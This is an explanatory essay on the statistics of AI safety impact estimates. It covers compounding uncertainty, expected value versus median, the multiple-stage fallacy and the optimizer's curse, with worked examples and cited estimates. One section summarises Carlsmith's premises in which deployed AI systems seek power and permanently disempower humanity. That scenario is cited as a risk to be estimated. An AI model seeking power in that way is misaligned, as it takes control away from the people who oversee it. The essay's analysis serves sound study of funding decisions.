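# How reliable are quantitative estimates of the impact of AI safety work?

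## What is an impact estimate for AI safety work, and what would make it reliable?

AI safety work is research, policy advocacy, training and other activity that aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An impact estimate is a number for how much good a project does, usually the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe, often per dollar. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, already publishes a similar number for global health donors, the amount its top charities spend to save a life. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for the AI safety equivalent, such as an estimate that $10 million to some organisation would produce a 0.01 to 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction from AI by 2035.

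Reductions this small are easier to express in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point of probability. Trazzi's example comes to between 1 and 10 basis points, at $1 million to $10 million per basis point. The unit also removes an ambiguity. Cutting a 10% risk "by 1%" could mean lowering it to 9% or to 9.9%, but cutting it by 100 basis points can only mean lowering it to 9%.

### Who uses the estimates

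In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide to the profession. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of funders' giving, lists Longview Philanthropy at $60 million for 2025 and an expected $350 million for 2026.

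According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmaking is less quantitative than grantmaking in some neighbouring fields. Grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with colleagues and the outcomes of similar grants. They use rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress.

Some funders rely on numbers much more. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators specified how much good further money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. Software combined their figures with the funder's own to produce $34.33 million of recommended grants. A Longview employee wrote in reply to Trazzi that Longview also uses cost-effectiveness estimates. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs a fund that uses an explicit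 model to split donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Its first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

Individuals and governments both have to decide how much to put into AI safety. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student choosing a career, calculated that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) asked what share of national income a country should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even with no weight on future generations.

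### An invented programme

The example below is fictional, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A funder is considering a $10 million research programme and assesses it with five factors.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that risk the research addresses | 20% | 2% |
| Chance the research succeeds | 5% | 0.1% |
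| Share of the addressed risk removed on success | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance nobody else would have done it | 30% | 0.003% |

The product is 0.003 percentage points, or 0.3 basis points. Dividing $10 million by 0.3 gives about $33 million per basis point.

The figure of 0.3 basis points is an expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability. There is a 1.5% chance (5% × 30%) that the research succeeds and nobody else would have done it, in which case the risk falls by 20 basis points (10% × 20% × 10%). In the other 98.5% of cases, the money achieves nothing.

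A funder who goes by expected value is indifferent between a safe project and a gamble with the same average return. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, which deals mainly with global health, says the funder would back either a near-certain return of 3,000x or a 10% chance of 30,000x. (A return of 1x means as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.) Not everyone is indifferent, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lets users choose a risk-averse setting that marks down a fund for its chance of having no effect or a harmful one.

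The fifth factor is included because funders care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. If another team would have done the same research anyway, the $10 million made no difference, however good the research. Hazem also put this factor at 30%, which he calls a judgment call that he could not derive from anything. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considered 18 real AI safety proposals at three levels of funding from a hypothetical donor: nothing, the full remaining amount and something in between. A project may go ahead even if the donor gives nothing, since other funders can step in. Rethink Priorities finds such effects hard to model because there is almost no data on what other funders would have done.

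An estimate can also count how much sooner a result arrives, instead of using a yes-or-no factor. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes this approach for medical research. Staff assume that someone would eventually have developed the treatment, and count only the years by which a grant brings it forward. For a trial of a cholesterol drug against tuberculosis, they first assumed one year. More than a year after making the grant, they thought three was closer, which on its own triples the estimated benefit.

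Impact "per dollar" can mean the impact of the average dollar or of the next one. A donor deciding where to give needs the second, marginal figure, but the average is often much easier to think about. *My cost effectiveness unit*, an essay by a donation adviser, illustrates the difference with partly placeholder numbers. Suppose all AI safety nonprofits together cost $1 billion a year and lower the chance of an AI takeover by 80 basis points, which is $12.5 million per basis point. Because of diminishing returns, 1% more money might add only 0.1% more value. The extra $10 million would then buy 0.08 basis points, at $125 million per basis point. The essay puts average cost-effectiveness at anywhere from 1.5 to 50 times the marginal figure.

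### Single numbers, spreads and priors

The $33 million figure is a point estimate, a single number. A distribution gives the range of values the quantity might take and how probable each is. Suppose the funder thinks the programme's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5% and the expected reduction is still 0.3 basis points, but it would be 0.06 basis points if the chance is 1% and 0.54 if it is 9%.

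The correct way to calculate dollars per basis point is to average the risk reduction across the two possibilities first, then divide the spending by that average. Averaging their costs directly, at about $167 million and $19 million per basis point, gives $93 million, nearly three times the right answer. A commenter on *My cost effectiveness unit* recommends quoting good per dollar instead of dollars per unit of good, partly because ordinary averages then work.

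Rethink Priorities gives every input a probability distribution and runs its model thousands to millions of times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation). It reduces the results to one score, which for a risk-neutral user is the expected value. Open Philanthropy staff rarely do this. More often, they calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic version alongside their best guess.

A funder usually has some view of a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. That view, expressed as a probability distribution, is called the prior. For example, a funder who has looked at many proposals might believe that most programmes cost well over $100 million per basis point. An estimate of $33 million would surprise that funder, and could mean that the programme is unusually good or that there is a mistake in the spreadsheet. *My cost effectiveness unit* notes that how far to change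 one's view depends on the prior evidence and on how confident one is in the numbers and the modelling.

### Wrong inputs and wrong models

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's inputs, and model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right structure at all. Hazem's career estimate ran into both. His calculator used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group then pointed out that its published figure, from 2022, was 25%. That is a parameter error of more than thirtyfold, and fixing it takes one keystroke. (The correction strengthened his conclusion, because a higher risk makes safety research look better.)

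Another commenter, the researcher Michael Dickens, pointed out that the formula did not allow for safety research that does harm. He believes much past research did harm, by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. Accounting for this would require adding a term to the model, not just changing its inputs, and could make the estimate negative.

The invented programme also has structural assumptions. Its research either succeeds completely or fails completely, and cannot backfire. The grant is worth nothing if someone else would have done the work, although getting the same result three years sooner might be worth a lot. Health economists call doubt about such assumptions structural uncertainty. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* reproduces a table that likens it to doubt about the form of a regression, such as whether the relationship is a straight line.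 The same table likens parameter uncertainty to the margin of error on a coefficient once the form is settled.

*Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on risk analysis, divides uncertainty more finely, into five levels. The first is uncertainty about events. Even if 1.5% is exactly right, nobody knows whether this programme will be among those that succeed. The second and third are uncertainty about parameters and about models. The fourth covers inadequacies that the modellers acknowledge, and the fifth covers inadequacies they do not know about. These last two lie outside the model, so running more simulations will not reduce them.

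*The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes data-driven models, whose results come primarily from observations, from theory-driven models, whose results come from assumptions. It advises readers to judge theory-driven results critically in light of those assumptions when data are lacking. Estimates like the one for the invented programme are clearly theory-driven.

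### Four meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean at least four things for an impact estimate, and an estimate may be reliable in one sense but not another.

They may mean that the estimates are unbiased on average, so that errors cancel over many uses. A funder who backed a hundred programmes at an estimated 0.3 basis points each should then expect about 30 basis points in total, though most of the programmes would achieve nothing. This is a property of the method, and any single estimate could still be far off. The property also weakens when the funder chooses the options with the highest estimates, because these tend to turn out worse than estimated (the optimizer's curse).

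A stricter standard is that this particular estimate be close to the truth. What counts as the truth isn't obvious, because nobody can rerun history without the programme. *My cost effectiveness unit* offers a workable approach, which is to compare the quick guess with the expected value one would settle on after thinking for a long time, rather than with what an oracle would say. If that value were 0.1 basis points, the estimate of 0.3 would be three times too high.

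A funder with a fixed budget may only need the estimates to rank the options correctly. This is often easier, because errors that two options share cancel out. Suppose a second programme is identical except that its chance of success is 10%, so it costs about $17 million per basis point. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, the costs rise to $333 million and $167 million, but the second programme is still exactly twice as cost-effective. The error no longer cancels when the funder compares either programme with work on pandemics, because the chance of an AI catastrophe then affects only the AI programme's estimate.

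Finally, an estimate can be accurate enough to base a decision on. How accurate it has to be depends on how far it lies from the funder's bar, the level of cost-effectiveness above which the funder will pay. *My cost effectiveness unit* quotes a bar of about $100 million per basis point, which the researcher Linch Zhang offered in 2021 with the warning that his thoughts were "very fragile". The invented programme clears that bar at an estimated $33 million. Suppose its chance of success is really 2% and not 5%. The true cost is then $83 million per basis point, so the estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5, but the funder was still right to pay. If the bar were $50 million, the same mistake would have led the funder to pay for a programme it should have refused.

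Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes a real grant of this kind, for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Its best guess was a return of about 6,500x, against a bar of about 2,000x, and moving any one input to the pessimistic end of its range still left the grant above the bar. It calls the estimate uncertain but strong enough to act on. Acting on it is reasonable if the inputs are unlikely to all be too optimistic at once. If every input is at its pessimistic end, the same arithmetic gives roughly 500x, which is below the bar.

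## What happens when many uncertain factors are multiplied?

The inputs to an estimate like the lead scanner's are unlikely to all turn out badly, so their errors partly cancel. But an estimate that multiplies many guesses is still much less certain than any one of them.

### How the errors combine

The five factors for the invented $10 million research programme multiply to 0.3 basis points. Suppose the funder thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that each factor's true value lies between a third of the guess and three times the guess (one standard deviation either way). For the 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, that range is 3.3% to 30%.

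Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log of the product is the sum of the logs of the factors. If the factors are independent (learning one would tell the funder nothing about the others), the variances of the logs also add. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The calculation then goes:

- The log of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3, or about 1.10, and so a variance of 1.21.
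- Five of these variances add up to 6.03.
- The square root of 6.03 is 2.46, and e^2.46 is about 12.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 12 at one standard deviation. If all five errors were always in the same direction, the factor would be 3^5, or 243.

If the log of each factor follows a bell curve, the log of the product does too, which makes the product lognormal. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here, that means the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 57 of its median, between 0.005 and 17 basis points. The corresponding cost is between $1.9 billion and $600,000 per basis point. There is about a one in three chance that the programme costs more per basis point than the funder's $100 million bar.

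Because variances add, the least certain factor contributes far more to the product's uncertainty than the others do. If the funder knew four of the factors to within a factor of 1.5 and the fifth only to within a factor of 10, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 11.5. Knowing the first four exactly would only reduce that to 10.

### The mean and the median

The estimate of 0.3 basis points used so far is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(variance/2), which here is e^3.02, or about 20. That makes the mean 6.1 basis points, at a cost of $1.6 million per basis point instead of $33 million.

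The gap arises because multiplying a number by 3 changes it more than dividing it by 3. If the guess is 10% and the true value is equally likely to be 30% or 3.3%, the average is 16.7%, since the upward error adds 20 points and the downward error removes fewer than 7. Multiplying five factors this uncertain compounds the effect.

Whether this changes the funder's estimate depends on whether the original guesses were means or medians. If each figure in the table was a mean, the product of 0.3 basis points is the correct mean for independent factors, and the median is 0.015. If each figure was a median, the mean is 6.1. People who type "5%" into a spreadsheet often haven't decided which they mean, and here the choice changes the answer twentyfold.

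A funder who goes by expected value needs the mean, which is unfortunately the less stable of the two. There is an 89% chance that the true value is below it, and the most favourable 1% of cases supply more than half of it. It also depends heavily on how unsure the funder claims to be:

| Uncertainty of each factor | Uncertainty of the product | 90% range, each way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
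| Factor of 2 | Factor of 4.7 | 13-fold | 3.3 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 12 | 57-fold | 20 |
| Factor of 4 | Factor of 22 | 164-fold | 122 |

Few people could say with confidence whether their guess about the success of a research programme is accurate to within a factor of 2 or a factor of 4. With the median fixed at 0.3 basis points, going from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4 raises the mean from 1 basis point to 37. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the programme look better, which should make a funder suspicious of the calculation.

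### Impossible probabilities and linked factors

Part of that very high mean comes from a mathematical mistake. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%. The guess for the programme's last factor, the chance that nobody else would have done the work, is 30%. With an uncertainty of a factor of 3, the lognormal gives a 14% chance that this factor exceeds 100%. Capping every factor at 100% cuts the mean from 6.1 to about 3.3 basis points, which is still about 11 times the median, since the median stays close to 0.3. A neater fix is to put the bell curve on the log of the odds, which always converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

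Correlation between the factors can add more uncertainty. Suppose the log of each factor has a correlation of 0.25 with the log of each other factor, perhaps because the same optimistic person guessed all five. The variance of the product's log is then double what it would be if the factors were independent, and the uncertainty grows from a factor of 12 to a factor of 32.

Negative correlation narrows the range, but it also makes the product of the averages too high. Suppose AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 19% and the research has a 1% chance of success. If it is easy, the figures are 1% and 9%. The averages are 10% and 5%, as in the funder's table, and they multiply to 0.5%. But multiplying within each case gives 0.19% and 0.09%, which average 0.14%. The programme's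 expected value falls from 0.3 to 0.084 basis points, and its cost rises from $33 million to $119 million per basis point. That is above the funder's bar, so relying on the table would have led to the wrong decision even though its averages were correct.

This kind of link seems likely in AI safety, because if the problem is hard, the risk is higher and research reduces it less. The link could also run the other way. For example, if people take precautions seriously only when the danger is obvious, safety research might be most useful when the risk is highest.

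### An early estimate for AI safety donations

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, gave a talk built around a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post by someone who had watched it, lists four factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| AI arrives before humanity dies out some other way | 80% |
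| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| Humanity manages to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves humanity | 30% |

These factors multiply to 7.7%, which the post gives as 7%. The New Atlantis (2009) report from the summit also gives 7%, along with 7 billion lives affected, but its reporter guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending. In the post, the figure is the chance of current work saving the world, an interpretation that fits the factors better.

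Salamon went on to a price, "something like 800 lives" per $100 of funding. With 7 billion lives at stake, a basis point is worth 700,000 lives, so this comes to less than $90,000 per basis point. That is over a thousand times cheaper than the $100 million bar. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower transition to advanced AI might reduce it by about an order of magnitude. She later wrote that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009, that her estimate was lower though still high, and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. (Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, answered estimates of this kind by arguing that donors should adjust them toward a prior.)

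The 7.7% could be too high by a much larger factor than it could be too low. Raising all four factors to 100% would multiply it by only 13, but the true value of the last factor could be 0.03% instead of 30%, which would divide it by a thousand. Nobody in the discussion of the post offered data that could have distinguished the 80% chance of AI killing everyone from a 40% chance. One reader objected that a figure like the 80% was "entirely devoid of content", which goes too far, since 80% is clearly a different claim from 1%.

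The post's own objection is to the structure of the estimate. Its writer gave a 20% chance that intelligence is "conceptually clean", a 60% chance that it is messy, and 20% to everything else. Salamon's figures, applied only to the clean case, came to 1.4%. In the messy case, the writer thought the institute's approach could do harm by discouraging work on making messy systems safe. A product of four probabilities can't be negative, so accounting for uncertainty in Salamon's inputs could not have revealed that possibility.

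### Breaking down the risk itself

The first row of the funder's table, the chance of an AI catastrophe, can be a chain of guesses too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the risk by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
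2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but are still attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

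He gave the first three premises 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. The other three bring the product down to about 5%. In May 2022, a little over a year after finishing the report, he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the probabilities can double the answer. If the first five each rise by about 15% of their value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, the product doubles even with the sixth unchanged. It would be hard to justify choosing 40% over 46% for a premise about the difficulty of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. If each of those five probabilities is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the rule for adding variances makes the product uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. The factor of 3 in the funder's first row is therefore not especially pessimistic.

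### Swapping single numbers for distributions

A different way of handling such chains comes from astronomy. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. The estimates are often large, so it seems puzzling that we see no sign of other civilisations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it comes from using single numbers for factors that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

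Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has intelligent life, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. At that rate, the chance of an empty galaxy is practically zero. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because some draws make the chance per star extremely small. With their own distributions for the Drake equation, the mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32.

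In 2022 Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. He replaced the single numbers in a chain of conditional probabilities with distributions. His headline estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He called this a very radical claim, given the contest's range of 7% to 35%.

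The analogy with the Fermi paradox is imperfect. In the toy example, using averages gave the right mean, 100 inhabited stars, but the wrong probability that the galaxy is empty, which depends on the whole distribution. An AI catastrophe is a single event, so its probability is just the mean. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. Someone who believes this should bet as though the chance were 15.5%. Bates's headline figure is instead a geometric average of the odds, which would give about 6% here. Some forecasters recommend the geometric average for combining different people's opinions, but the ordinary average is the right one for a single person's uncertainty about which world they live in. Commenters pressed Bates on this point.

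His distribution is still useful. If most of the danger comes from a minority of high-risk worlds, finding out whether ours is one of them could be very valuable, and he recommended that funders spend significantly more on doing so. He acknowledged that his essay also kept the structure of the chain fixed. A commenter argued that allowing other routes to catastrophe would raise the risk substantially. He agreed for AI disasters in general, but thought it could raise or lower the risk in the contest's narrower scenario. In a follow-up, he allowed alignment to be solved before or after dangerous AI arrived, and the estimated risk fell by about a third.

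### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains can also make an estimate far too low. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the Singularity Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

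Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. First, they forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened, or they know they should but don't adjust far enough. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so the fifth should look much easier. Second, they leave out other routes to the same outcome. Third, they tend to pick middling probabilities, so adding enough stages can drive the product toward zero. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, but if the right conditional probability is 75% for each, the answer is 18%.

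He also criticised a calculation by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had found no other plausible route to revival. But he conceded that it is hard to adjust fully for imagined events, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failing.

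Kaufman defended the method in general with the example of conversion funnels, where a business estimates how many visitors will complete each step toward a purchase. He said these estimates do well, and much better than guessing the total directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. However, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers for questions like AI takeover. The evidence on both sides is thin. Funnels are also a favourable case, because a business can count how many people reached each step, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

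Carlsmith discussed these biases before giving his numbers. He accepted that his total is a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. But when alternative routes are counted, overestimating the probability of each one can greatly inflate the total. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, but if the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is only 18%.

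### Which error is larger

Random errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a bias that every step shares grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each estimate has a random error of a factor of 3 and is also too low by a factor of 1.5. The combined bias is then larger than the combined random error in chains of eight or more steps. If the random factor is only 1.5 and the bias 1.2, the bias is larger from five steps on. Chains of fairly likely events, such as Silver's and Carlsmith's, look more like this second case, so the multiple-stage fallacy is a serious worry for them.

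Impact estimates for projects also contain factors that may be tiny, and for these the tendency to choose middling probabilities makes the estimate too high instead of too low. Suppose someone assigns 80% to each of five steps that should be 95%. This makes the product 2.4 times too low. If they also assign 1% to a research programme whose real chance of success is 0.1%, that error alone would make the product 10 times too high. Together, the errors make the overall estimate about 4 times too high.

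Conditioning can also lower an estimate. The invented programme is given a 30% chance that nobody else would have done the work, but the calculation should use the chance given that the research succeeds. That might be 15%, because research that succeeds was probably promising beforehand, and promising research attracts other teams. Leaving out alternative routes can also make the estimate too high or too low. The programme might help in ways the table omits, such as by training researchers who later do something more useful, or it might speed up dangerous AI.

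One way to check an estimate is to redo it with the steps grouped differently. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, using versions with fewer premises and versions phrased in terms of things going well, and adjusted his probabilities until all the versions were consistent. This check can reveal that a total depends on how many steps someone happened to list, but it can't correct a belief that is wrong in every version.

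## Why does the option with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

A funder usually compares several proposals and picks the one with the highest estimate. A proposal can come top because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so the winner tends to fall short of its estimate even if the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect for decision analysts, who advise on choices such as how to develop an oil field.

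Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. The estimate comes from a limited study, which might cost $50,000. The disappointment is the estimate minus the true value.

### Three options worth nothing

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example:

1. Three options all have a true value of exactly zero.
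2. An analyst estimates each one. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.
3. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight.
4. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The option is really worth zero, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

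The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The general proof compares the winner, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's gap, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's gap. The best option's gap averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the best option is the same whatever the estimates turn out to be. The winner's gap must therefore average zero or more.

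### When the true values differ

Disappointment is greatest when the three options are identical, since even perfect estimates would show no difference between them. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, where Δ is the separation in standard errors. As Δ grows, the analyst picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks.

The figures Smith and Winkler first published for this case were wrong. After a reader, Tim Nieman, alerted them, they issued a correction that traced the problem to an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007).

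| Separation (Δ) | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper therefore understated the effect, by a factor of about four at a separation of 2.0. When the true values are one standard error apart, nearly two thirds of the disappointment remains, but a reader of the 2006 figures could conclude that modest differences between options make the curse negligible.

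### Overstating the winner and choosing the wrong one

Suppose the charity with the highest estimate is credited with saving 300 lives per million dollars but really saves 230, while the best charity would have saved 250. The estimate is 70 lives above the chosen charity's true value and 50 above the best charity's. Researchers have called both of these gaps the winner's curse, but *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes them. Choosing the wrong charity saves 20 fewer lives per million dollars, and this loss can be small even when the overstatement is large.

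In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator estimating the value of 30 charities. The true values followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the highest estimate was typically about 50 lives per million dollars, or about 25%, too high.

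A formula in *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. The variance of the estimates is 100² + 50², or 12,500, so their standard deviation is about 112. The highest of 30 estimates should be about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, at 228 lives. True differences between charities account for 10,000 of the 12,500, or 80%, a share Arbuzov calls the reliability. The true value of the charity with the highest estimate should therefore average 80% of 228, or about 183 lives, which makes its estimate 25% too high on average.

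The evaluator in this simulation should still fund the top charity. It was actually the best in slightly more than half of the runs, and when it wasn't, it was usually in the top three. No other charity had a higher expected value, because the same 80% applied to all of them and didn't change their order.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar point in *The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 blog post about titotal's essay. He wrote that the curse is that a naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. In 2007 he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had independently studied the same problem in decision trees, where a planner picks the better of two actions in each of many situations, then averages the results to value the whole plan. Likewise, if a fund adds up the estimates for all the grants it made, the total will probably be too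 high, even if every grant was the best choice available.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

A comment on Muehlhauser's post gives an example in which the top estimate is the wrong choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins. The first is accurately labeled 50. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine boxes actually contain 45 coins, including the one labeled 60. With nine labels subject to random error, at least one was quite likely to exceed 50.

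titotal's second simulation has the same structure. Fifteen of the charities were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives as before, and fifteen were "speculative", with errors of 200. The true values came from the same distribution for both. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of the time this was the wrong choice.

For the speculative charities, true differences account for only 10,000 of the estimates' variance of 50,000, or 20%. The top speculative estimate averages about 388 lives, but the charity it belongs to saves only 20% of that on average, or 78 lives. For the grounded charities, the top estimate averages about 194 lives and the share is 80%, so the charity saves about 155. An evaluator who always chose the top grounded charity would save nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

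Carefully evaluated proposals are at a disadvantage in such a ranking. Arbuzov considers an auction in which the item is worth the same to all ten bidders, but only one knows its exact value. That bidder has the highest estimate only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A perfectly evaluated proposal would rank first just as rarely against nine equally good but roughly evaluated ones.

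### When nobody knows which estimates are noisy

An evaluator who can tell grounded charities from speculative ones can treat them differently. Often the evaluator can't see which estimates are noisy, and then a very high estimate is itself a sign of noise. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in a 2012 paper that, for a similar reason, the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. As Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck*, the agents in the model differ in skill, but they differ more in how strongly early success leads to more success. The very best results therefore go mostly to agents for whom this effect is strong, and the agents just below the top have the highest expected skill.

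titotal's charities show something similar if the evaluator can't see which group each belongs to. An estimate of 225 lives then implies an expected true value of about 86 lives, while an estimate of 350 implies only about 80. The higher figure is much more likely to belong to a speculative charity, and that slightly outweighs the extra 125 lives. Between 200 and 400, a higher estimate carries almost no information about which charity is better.

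Liu and Tsay report a real example from the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit typically reached only between 40 and 45 with their next single. The acts with the best predicted follow-up had peaked between 22 and 30. Popularity leads to more popularity in music far more than it does in grant-makers' impact estimates, so this is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large for those estimates.

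Errors with long tails can have the same effect even when every estimate is equally noisy. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated firms whose performance was the sum of skill, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and luck. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a performance of 10 makes high skill almost certain. If luck follows a curve with very long tails (a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom), a performance of 10 implies only a 55% chance of high skill. With this curve, the chance of high skill peaks at 72%, at a performance of about 1.6.

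In the simulation, the worst 10% of firms dropped out each period and new ones replaced them. When each firm's luck was long-tailed and fixed for life, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When luck was redrawn every period, selection worked properly. This is a reason for funders to have a second team estimate shortlisted proposals from scratch, since the first team's errors would otherwise persist through every round of selection. A second estimate helps less if it starts from the same assumptions.

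### Caution, intuition and shared errors

Deliberately cautious estimates don't necessarily solve the problem. Thaler (1988) describes 48 auctions in which students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, 36% too low, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* finds that winners are more likely to overbid when the item's value is more uncertain and when there are more bidders. Both conditions apply to a funder reading many proposals about an uncertain technology.

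Ranking options by gut feeling instead of a spreadsheet doesn't help either. titotal points out that this may add error, and that bad assumptions and arithmetic mistakes cause the curse just as random noise does. Searching for the best option can also lead a funder to one whose value the model gets wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on past data but recommends a treatment with no real benefit. The model's estimate for that treatment is comparable to the benefit of the best treatment available.

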